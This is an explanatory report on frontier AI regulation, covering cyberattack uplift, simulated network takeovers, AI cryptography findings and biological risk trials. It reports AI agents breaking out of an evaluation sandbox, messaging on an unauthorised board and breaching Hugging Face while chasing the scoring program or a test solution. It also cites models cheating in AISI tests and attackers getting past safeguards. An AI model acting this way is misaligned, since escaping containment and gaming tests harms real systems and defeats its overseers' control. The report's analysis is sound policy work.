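# Frontier AI models, cyber and biological threats, and the regulatory line between frontier and everyday AI

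## What is a frontier model, and what is an everyday AI application?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, so which models qualify changes as AI advances. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a May memo from the think tank Third Way, lists seven, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. An everyday application is a product or use of AI that serves an ordinary purpose, such as drafting letters, filtering spam or answering customers' questions. Governments increasingly treat the most capable models as a national-security matter because these models could contribute to cyberattacks and biological weapons, but they would mostly like to leave ordinary AI products alone. To do both, they need a line between the two. The terms don't provide one because "frontier" describes a model and "everyday" describes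 a use, so a frontier model can power an everyday application without the customer knowing.

Some writers include danger in the definition. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. (A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks.) This definition usually covers the same models as "state of the art" does, but not always. A state-of-the-art model might turn out to be harmless, and a model that is good at finding security flaws keeps that skill after a better model appears. Statutes add their own, different definitions.

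### From trained model to user

Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, searched the academic literature and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents for definitions. They found the border between "model" and "system" blurred and proposed a practical one. They define a model as trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and an architecture (the pattern of calculation that uses those numbers). A model does very little by itself. A system consists of one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that connects these to any other components, such as standing instructions, a filter on requests, a store of documents, or tools like a web browser. An application is a system that somebody has set up for a particular purpose, and users send their requests to it.

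Different people control each link. Suppose a letting agency uses correspondence software that runs on a frontier model. The developer trained the model, including to refuse certain requests, and decided whom to offer it to. The software company wrote the standing instructions and connected the tenants' records. The agency decided that its staff would use the product for letters but not, say, for choosing tenants. The software company and the agency are both deployers, meaning they put the model to use in a product or an organisation. The agency's clerk decides what to type, and often only the clerk knows why. One company can also control several links, as OpenAI does by training the models behind ChatGPT and running ChatGPT itself.

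The middle links affect what the whole system can do. Anderljung and colleagues compare a model to a carpenter, whose abilities depend partly on the tools available. Giving a model a calculator, a search engine or control of a mouse and keyboard makes the combination more capable, though the model itself has barely changed. The same is true of dangerous abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Claude Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks in controlled tests, where the institute had explicitly directed it to attack and given it network access. Its developer, Anthropic, announced the model in April 2026 and withheld it from general release. Sexton argues that rules written for models will not cover agent products such as OpenAI Codex, Claude Cowork and the open-source OpenClaw, which let a model operate a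 computer over many steps, because these products are systems rather than models.

Where a court or regulator draws the line between a model and the system built on it can decide who answers for a harm. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of a chatbot application, AlienChat, of producing obscene material. The court held them responsible, rather than the developer of the underlying model, because components they had added to the system had drawn out the behaviour. In Italy, the data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train its model. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures to the system, although the data may well have remained embedded in the model. In a third case, the facial recognition company Clearview AI argued that its algorithm was a neutral model, separate from its database of faces.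 It still operates in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. This case is weaker evidence, because Sun and colleagues attribute that split mainly to differences in privacy law.

The EU AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models and providers of systems different duties, but it never defines "AI model", as the conference version of *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* points out. This leaves it unclear when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a model provider's obligations.

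### Capability and stakes

Under the AI Act, one of the features that make a model general-purpose is that developers can integrate it "into a variety of downstream systems or applications", in the wording that Aspen Digital reproduces. Mythos Preview is an example. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of the model, lists gains in software engineering, reasoning, knowledge work and help with research alongside the ability to find and exploit security flaws. One set of parameters has all these abilities, so the same model can draft an email and search a program for weaknesses. Whether that search is a service or a crime depends on who owns the program and what the user does next.

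It helps, then, to ask two separate questions: how capable is the model, and how much harm could this particular use do?

| | Low-stakes use | High-stakes use |
|---|---|---|
| **Frontier model** | Drafting letters for an office | Helping an intruder break into a hospital's network |
| **Modest model** | Filtering spam | Screening job applicants |

The two high-stakes cells call for different remedies. A screening tool that wrongly rejects applicants harms identifiable people, and the employer who bought it is easy to find and has reason to obey the law. Hiring rules can bind that employer whatever model runs the tool. An intruder is hard to find and has no such reason to comply, so governments usually turn to the model's developer instead. But the developer's decisions apply to the whole top row, so any duty or restriction on the model also affects the office drafting letters, at least a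 little. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) distinguishes between regulating models, their uses and the companies that build them, and prefers regulating the companies for frontier AI.

Some specialised models fit the table badly because they have modest general ability but are very dangerous in one field. Anderljung and colleagues mention a drug-discovery system that researchers redirected to look for toxic molecules. It proposed over 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. They still exclude such narrow models from "frontier AI", reasoning that anyone who builds a model to maximise toxicity intends the harm or should foresee it, and that more targeted law suits the case better. The exclusion is reasonable, but it means that frontier regulation won't cover every dangerous model.

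### The basic vocabulary

**Training compute** is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Sexton compares it to counting how often the beads move on an abacus. Lawmakers like the measure because a developer can estimate it before training and an outsider can check it afterwards. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, gives the main reservation, which is that compute is a proxy for capability, capability is a proxy for risk, and more efficient methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute.

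**Uplift** is how much more a person can achieve with a model than with other available resources, such as a search engine, a textbook or a knowledgeable friend. A model that only repeats information found in any library gives little uplift, even if its answer looks alarming. Uplift also depends on the person, since a novice may gain a lot from help that an expert would not need.

An ability is **dual-use** when it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. Many cybersecurity abilities are dual-use, because a defender must find a flaw before repairing it. To monitor Mythos Preview, Anthropic sorts requests into three groups: uses that are almost never innocent, such as building computer worms; uses that are sometimes innocent but could do great damage, such as writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw); and uses that are frequently innocent, such as looking for vulnerabilities.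 In later models for general release, the company plans to block the first group, and the second in many or most cases. The third group is harder to handle. Anderljung and colleagues observe that harmfulness may depend almost entirely on context that a developer cannot see, and that nearly every attempt to stop bad uses hinders some good ones.

**Safeguards** are measures that limit misuse: refusals trained into the model, classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers), account monitoring, and limits on who gets access. They are distinct from the model's capabilities. Anthropic uses a "helpful only" version of its model, which has no safeguards, in some of its risk tests, so a test result means little unless the reader knows which version was tested. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio,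 reported tests in which sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when allowed ten attempts. Developers therefore combine several safeguards, so that if one fails, another may still stop the misuse.

An **open-weight model** is one whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download. The developer cannot withdraw downloaded copies or enforce safeguards on them, because they run on other people's machines. The 2026 edition of the safety report found that misuse of such models is harder to prevent and trace, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. Weights can also become public without the developer's consent. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for it, but users posted the weights on several websites within a week, as Anderljung and colleagues recount.

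**Distillation** is training a cheaper model on the outputs of a more capable one. In March 2023, Stanford researchers used sample answers from an OpenAI model to adjust LLaMA, trying to recreate ChatGPT for less than $600. They soon took the result, Alpaca, offline over cost and safety concerns, but the code for repeating the work stayed public. Someone can therefore try to imitate a frontier model cheaply, though the low price doesn't show that Alpaca was as good as the original.

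### What makes a risk one of national security

Most harms from AI fall under consumer protection, employment law or ordinary criminal law. Sexton lists discrimination, deepfakes, scams and non-consensual intimate imagery, none of which requires a frontier model. Congress addressed non-consensual intimate imagery with the Take It Down Act, which punishes people who distribute the images but does not regulate the tools used to make them. This approach works tolerably well when police can find the perpetrator and a court can help the victim afterwards.

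Four features put a risk outside that category. One is scale, because a single incident might kill many people or disrupt services a whole country depends on, and no compensation scheme can repair that. Another is the adversary, because a hostile government or terrorist group does not fear a fine and may be beyond arrest. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) notes that China had already used Anthropic's models to automate a spying campaign against 30 organisations.

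The target of an attack also matters. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports Anthropic's concern that attackers will use the next generation of models against the software that runs banking, medical care, logistics, energy and transport. Much of that infrastructure is privately owned, and some of its operators are small. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those that need help (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026).

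The last feature is secrecy. Governments will not share some of what they know about weapons, their own networks and their adversaries' methods with private companies, so developers cannot fully test their models against those dangers. This is why the order makes its test of cyber capability classified and has the director of the National Security Agency designate models.

Few risks have all four features, and the boundary is a matter of degree. A criminal gang's ransom attack that shuts down a hospital involves no foreign state and no secrets, but most governments would still treat it as more than a consumer protection issue.

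### How the term reached Washington

In "Frontier AI Regulation" (July 2023), Anderljung and 23 co-authors mainly described severely dangerous capabilities that they expected but that the models then in use did not yet appear to have. Their definition of a frontier model covered any that *could* have such capabilities, because many of the precautions they proposed had to be taken before anyone knew whether a model did. They conceded that the definition was too imprecise to serve as law. The group came from universities and research institutes and also from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so companies that stood to face the rules helped frame them.

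President Biden's October 2023 executive order used the term "dual-use foundation model" for much the same idea. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the definition covered broadly trained models that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious security risk. Its examples were making it easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyber operations, and evading human control. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards. The order required developers to report on such models and used a compute threshold as a temporary test of which ones qualified.

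President Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term, in January 2025. Three days later he signed a replacement that, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, effectively ended the safety testing requirements.

The subject came back on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and offered it only to a selected group of more than 40 organisations for defensive work. Logan Graham, who leads the company's team for testing dangerous capabilities, told Axios that rivals would have similar models in six to 18 months. But by 5 May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) was already describing OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as a match for Mythos Preview, and reporting that the White House was considering an order on vetting new models. The Commerce Department had just announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft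 and xAI.

Mythos was probably not the only cause of the reversal, though Platformer credits it alone. One source told Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) that officials had been working on a related security framework before the model appeared. Sceptics also thought that Anthropic had exaggerated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) records that some of them pointed to GPT-5.5's equal scores on a range of cyber benchmarks. But equal scores give a government little reassurance, since they mean that two companies had such a model.

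Order 14409 followed on 2 June. It included a voluntary framework for early government access and introduced the term "covered frontier model", but left officials to set the threshold. In *President Trump Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Review*, lawyers at the firm Steptoe expected the term to cover highly capable general-purpose systems with advanced cyber skills, but not routine business AI models or narrow-purpose tools.

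## What do frontier models add to cyberattacks?

Order 14409 singles out models for their cyber capability alone, so it matters how much that capability helps attackers. In the attacks governments have described so far, AI mostly made familiar methods faster and cheaper and let less skilled people use them. Tests from late 2026 suggest that the newest models can do more. Two of them worked out, without help, how to take over a simulated company network that its builders had tried to make secure. It is still uncertain whether they could do this to a real network with people defending it.

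### The stages of an intrusion

An intrusion usually starts with reconnaissance, in which the attacker finds out which systems an organisation runs and which of them face the internet. The attacker then needs a way in, such as an unrepaired software flaw or a stolen password. The first machine is rarely the valuable one, so the intruder moves through the network, collecting passwords and permissions, before stealing data, sabotaging equipment or demanding a ransom. Most of this is patient trial and error. Skilled people are scarce and can attend to only a few targets at once, which has limited how much damage one group can do.

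Early uses of language models barely affected that limit. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team reported on LameHug, a malicious program that sent plain-language task descriptions to a model and ran the code it returned. Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE* (2025) links LameHug to the Russian hacking group APT28 and reports that human operators had scripted all the control, leaving the model only low-level work.

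A year later, attackers had what security agencies call agentic offensive frameworks. These connect a model to ordinary hacking tools so that it can plan a step, read the result and adjust the next attempt. The best documented is ARTEX, published in July 2026. Its developer said it was only for authorised penetration testing, in which a company pays people to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. On 13 November the FBI warned that intruders were using ARTEX to automate work "from reconnaissance through data exfiltration" (quoted in The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*, 2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. The tool produces noisy traffic that may set off alarms, but it often finishes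 before anyone can organise a response.

ARTEX doesn't include a model, so users have to connect one. Some have connected Claude or GPT models, but the FBI found that attackers mostly chose DeepSeek's Flash models, which are cheap and showed no observable guardrails when a request looked like penetration testing. This is a problem for any policy aimed at frontier models, because much of the current automated attack activity doesn't seem to need the most capable models.

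The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said on 30 November that the frameworks change neither attackers' techniques nor the vulnerabilities they target. They add speed and scale, according to the alert described in MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reached much the same view after seeing a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September.

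### Espionage, crime and cyberwarfare

States and criminals use many of the same tools for different ends. Criminals want money, while states may want to steal secrets (espionage) or damage another country's systems, which is what "cyberwarfare" most naturally means. Almost all the public evidence of AI use in cyberattacks concerns crime and espionage.

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed the first large espionage case, a Chinese campaign against some 30 organisations. The company estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at a handful of decision points. The group got into only a few of its targets, and Claude sometimes reported finding passwords that did not work. All of these figures come from Anthropic's own investigation.

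iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) describes several more cases from autumn 2026. Microsoft attributed an October attack through the backup company ConnectWise to a China-aligned group, which used ARTEX to try to enter more than 2,250 customers' systems. The security firm Huntress confirmed at least 162 break-ins. Another firm, CrowdStrike, said a Chinese espionage group it calls Vapor Panda had used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine. The Vanguard USA, also citing CrowdStrike, gives a very different figure: about 140 targets breached in 11 days. The number of organisations targeted can be many times higher than the number breached, and the larger number tends to appear in headlines.

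South Korean police arrested seven people accused of attacking more than 90 organisations and stealing about 8.2 million records, mostly with ARTEX. This is probably the clearest illustration of uplift so far, since seven people would struggle to attack that many organisations by hand. But the size of the uplift is unknown, because nobody knows what the same seven could have done with older automated tools.

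One of the autumn's most destructive state cyberattacks points to neglected equipment, and no one has shown that frontier models played a part. In October hackers took over refrigeration controllers at around 700 French sites, mostly supermarkets, and turned up the temperature overnight. They also hit several small hydroelectric plants. France blamed a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, according to MTPR's *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge attacks* (2026). At least 15 fires broke out. Experts thought the attack had been easy, and the company behind many of the units said that several were obsolete or ran outdated software, according to The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks*. That report mentions AI only as a subject of speculation.

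Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI tools appeared to have enabled the late November attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, but the government has named neither the attackers nor the tools. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) rightly cautions against treating his remark as a forensic finding. The NCSC judges it highly likely that AI-powered malware will feature in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028.

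### What the simulated attacks measured

Real cyberattacks rarely show how much a model did alone, but simulations do, because the tester controls what help the model gets. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built the most informative public series of these simulations.

AISI's simplest tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden string of text. On expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. Each exercise tests one skill, but a real intrusion requires many in sequence. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network in which a full attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to complete takeover. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that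 Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

Anthropic then supplied a later checkpoint of the same model, saved after further training. It finished the first network in 6 of 10 attempts and also solved a second, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system and which no earlier model had solved.

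| Model | Simulated network | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | None |
| Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
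| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

AISI also estimates how quickly models' cyber capabilities are improving. It measures a task's length by the time human experts need for it, then estimates the longest task a model can complete with 80% reliability. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. The length would almost triple in a year at the first rate and grow almost sixfold at the second. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

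These estimates become unreliable at the top end. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI limited how much text it could process. The tasks therefore can't show how much further the model's ability extends. AISI said in May that it could not tell whether the two models marked a one-off jump or a new, faster trend.

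OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets a threshold for "Critical" cyber capability. A model meets it if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its forthcoming GPT-6 Astra met this threshold, and on 1 September it designated the model Critical. Fortune (2026) reported that in one internal test on 20 serious vulnerabilities, the model found and used two further flaws that nobody had known about.

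Irregular, an outside evaluator, was more reserved. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but its testers saw no successful attacks against fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's definition, which refers to hardened systems in both tests. OpenAI may have chosen to be cautious, or the two organisations may mean different things by "hardened".

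AISI's newest result, published on 1 December, bears on this disagreement. It comes from Zero Energy, a simulation of a fictional research company's network that AISI spent five months building with a US security firm and advice from the NCSC. AISI had deliberately built a route to the goal into its earlier networks, but it knew of none in this one, which also had much stronger protections, including automated monitoring for malicious activity. The models received only an objective. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier networks. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

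AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, but Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that the first attempt succeeded. AISI believes the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models, according to the Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* (2026).

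### From a simulation to a real network

A model that takes over Zero Energy every time clearly has some strong capability. But AISI lists many caveats, some more important than others, that affect how much a government should infer from this result.

The absence of defenders is probably the most important. Zero Energy had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to notice an intruder and shut it out. The Last Ones lacked even defensive software, and neither test penalised models for setting off alarms. Irregular's results suggest that this matters. It scored GPT-6 Astra at 100% for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For evading detection, the skill that an attended network would test hardest, it scored the new model at only 52%, against 51% for the older one. However, the median run took 15 hours, so an attack could fit inside a weekend, and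 many organisations have nobody watching their networks at all.

The models also started closer to the goal than AISI intended. A mistake in the network's setup let them reach internal services immediately, though without login credentials, so they didn't have to break in from outside. Mathur rightly stresses this difference in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The current result applies to an attacker who already has a foothold in the network, and AISI plans to test both starting positions.

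The safeguards were also off, and a person using the public version of Astra would have to get past them first. OpenAI reports that when testers tried to talk the model into giving disallowed cyber help, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who can keep retrying may find the remaining 8.5% useful, but OpenAI also monitors accounts and can close them. Safeguards protect the public only while someone can enforce them, so they offer little protection against misuse of stolen or open-weight models. The NCSC expects open models with comparable cyber skill during 2027.

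AISI also chose the target and gave the model a single, well-defined goal. Real attackers have to decide whom to attack, recognise what is valuable and make use of it. The fictional network was small and entirely on the company's premises, without the cloud services, staff and accumulated old equipment of a real one. This could have made it easier or harder to attack than a real network, where clutter confuses intruders but also leaves forgotten weaknesses. Cheating can also make models look more skilled than they are. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes separate AISI tests in which models broke the rules in roughly 8 to 14% of runs.

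Other limitations suggest that the models can do more than the test showed. AISI did not measure what a human expert could do with the model's help, and it thinks that better supporting software or a larger budget would improve the results. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, took what seems a sensible middle position. He said the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, given the security practices his agency commonly sees.

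The gap between simulated and real attacks is not always wide. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke out of the exercise and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. No human attacker was involved. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), the research non-profit METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked. The Decoder had earlier reported that they were trying to take a test's solution.

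OpenAI says that Astra was not involved in the breach, so less capable models were enough to break into a real technology company. This is stronger evidence than any simulation that models' hacking skills work against real systems. Few ordinary attackers can run a thousand agents inside a leading laboratory, however, so the breach is weaker evidence of what they could do. It also raises a different problem from misuse, because screening customers does not stop a developer's own agents.

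### What AI companies found about cryptography

Intruders normally get around encryption, for instance by stealing a password. Breaking the encryption itself would be far worse, because the same few algorithms protect banking, private messages and government secrets everywhere. In late November 2026, rumours spread that an AI company had done something like this.

Anthropic published a more modest result on 30 November. Unreleased Claude models had found a new attack on some of the mathematical problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two encryption standards that the US government issued in 2024. Both are meant to resist quantum computers, which are still in development and could break many older schemes. The two standards rely on problems that seem very hard to solve about lattices, which are grid-like structures in many dimensions.

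The new attack is asymptotically faster than earlier ones, meaning that the computation it requires grows more slowly as keys get longer. It would be faster for long enough keys, but for the keys people actually use, it is far slower than existing attacks. It also needs a quantum computer. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 researchers, estimated that the number of quantum operations required has at least 302 digits, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). In NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), independent researchers say the machine would require more atoms than the observable universe contains.

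This helps explain why the White House said on 3 December that recent discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (CNA, 2026). It was repeating an assessment that three US security offices had issued the day before, after consulting the companies.

But the published papers may not be the whole explanation. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) notes that the offices' statement also said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography currently in use, without saying which. Outsiders cannot check the government's judgement about discoveries they haven't seen. The National Security Agency, one of the three offices, issued separate advice calling the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat". Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam told ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* that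 the two statements address different questions. Hardly anyone can read well-encrypted data today, but spies can store it and decrypt it years later, so anything that must stay secret for decades is already exposed to future discoveries.

Some people thought the episode overblown, and they have a point about the panic. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes Mert Mumtaz, who runs a cryptocurrency infrastructure firm and called it a "nothingburger", and the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who considered the research very significant but asked why Anthropic had let fear build up before publication. The result still deserves attention because, unlike in the ARTEX attacks, models contributed new knowledge and not just speed. Anthropic says its long-term confidence in this family of lattices has fallen, and the review group expects researchers to improve the attack soon. Nobody knows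 whether such improvements could ever make it practical.

### Who gains first, attackers or defenders?

Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT, drew an encouraging lesson from the lattice papers, telling NPR that people with the best AI models should try to break cryptography because only surviving such attempts would make him trust it more. The same reasoning applies to ordinary software. A company that searches its own program for flaws can see all the code and start before release, which an intruder usually can't. One repair can then protect every customer who installs it. Anthropic followed this reasoning when it gave Mythos Preview first to organisations that maintain critical software, including the Linux Foundation. OpenAI began reporting the two previously unknown flaws that Astra had found to the affected software's maintainers. A firm might also pay roughly $168, the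 cost of a median Zero Energy run, to attack its own network before an intruder does.

The main argument that attackers will gain first is that a repair protects nobody until they install it. Haigh now advises organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours, not days, which many small ones cannot do. Attackers are already quick. Research by the security company Elastic found that they used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection. Elastic sells defensive software, so it has an interest in alarming people, but the FBI's three-hour figure also suggests that attackers move quickly. ARTEX is particularly effective against neglected systems, such as supplier portals and old services. The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026) reports that Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, expects AI to expose vulnerabilities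 that people have tolerated "for far too long".

Much depends, then, on how long defenders have the better tools to themselves. Mythos Preview had a rival from OpenAI within about a month. The NCSC cites AISI as reporting that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to six months. A large software company can search its main products for flaws in that time, but a rural hospital would have little time to replace equipment that no longer receives updates.

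The effect of frontier models probably varies by organisation. Companies that write widely used software, and large organisations with their own security staff, seem likely to benefit early. Small operators with old systems are likely to lose early, because attacks now take little enough effort to make them worthwhile targets. Over a longer period, defenders could gain the advantage as AI-checked software replaces what is in use today, but nobody has data on that yet.

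### Why hacking skill overlaps with programming skill

A developer can't simply remove a model's cyber skill and leave everything else intact, because finding a security flaw is a form of debugging. A programmer reads code, works out what it does with unexpected input and notices where the behaviour differs from what its author intended. An intruder does the same and then exploits the difference. Programmers also often write a short program that triggers a fault, much as an exploit does, to prove that the fault exists and later that they have repaired it. In Zero Energy, AISI saw models form hypotheses, run experiments and fix their own tools, which good engineers also do in their daily work.

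Test scores are consistent with this. Between 2023 and 2025, success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% to around 50%, while success on hour-long software tasks rose from below 5% to over 40%, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI calculates from METR's data that the length of software tasks models can complete has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to its February figure of 4.7 months for cyber tasks. These parallel gains don't show that one causes the other, and general improvements in reasoning probably drive both.

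Attackers' choice of tools supports a similar conclusion. LameHug ran on an ordinary coding model from Alibaba. An intruder combined ARTEX with agents built on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, to attack three South Korean banks, and exposed the data of about 67,000 people.

The skills used in cyberattacks and everyday programming don't completely overlap. Evading detection has few uses in everyday programming, and it is the only ability in Irregular's tests that barely changed between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. A developer could plausibly hold back skills like this with little effect on ordinary customers. But customers want models that can find and fix flaws, so developers have turned to restricting who may use a model's full cyber abilities. For the same reason, a government that designates models by cyber skill, as Order 14409 does, will tend to pick out the ones that software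 companies most want to use.

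## What do frontier models add to biological threats?

Frontier models contain a great deal of dangerous biological knowledge, but it is much less clear how much they help anyone make a weapon. In the only large laboratory trial so far, novices with AI models did no better overall than novices with only the internet. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and developers say they can't rule out serious help from newer ones, especially to people with some training. There is less direct evidence than for cyberattacks, and that will probably remain true because nobody can run a realistic test of a biological attack.

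### Knowledge and the other barriers

Making a biological weapon takes hands-on laboratory skill, materials, equipment and a motive, as well as knowledge. Some of these barriers were already falling without much help from AI. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, notes that laboratory protocols are widely available online, that companies sell synthetic DNA (though many check orders for dangerous sequences), and that people can contract out parts of the laboratory work.

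Biological attacks are very rare, and the most important barrier may be lack of intent. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, observes that most people don't want to commit terrorism. The few who do seldom have the expertise and resources to build a biological weapon. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that AI will supply the expertise they lack.

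People argue most about hands-on skill, often called tacit knowledge because it is hard to write down. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, makes the sceptical case in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, saying that producing a virus takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping. Delicate experiments fail, and a textbook can't teach someone to work out why.

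Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), of the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the term “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, so an attacker's inexperience does little to protect the public. Imperiale's point suggests otherwise, because even a known procedure can fail in ways that a beginner doesn't understand.

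The threat also depends on who is getting help. A novice needs help with almost everything and often can't tell a good answer from a bad one. A trained group already has a laboratory and may only want specialist expertise it lacks, or faster planning and data analysis. Such groups are far rarer than novices, but they start much closer to a working weapon. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, suggests that people with university-level training in biology may gain more from a model than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

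### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial in a Massachusetts laboratory in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had minimal laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They knew the goal of each task but had to find a method themselves and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

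The main measure was whether people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

These low totals limit what we can learn from the trial. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish. They calculate that, at the completion rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, so it could easily have missed a fairly important effect.

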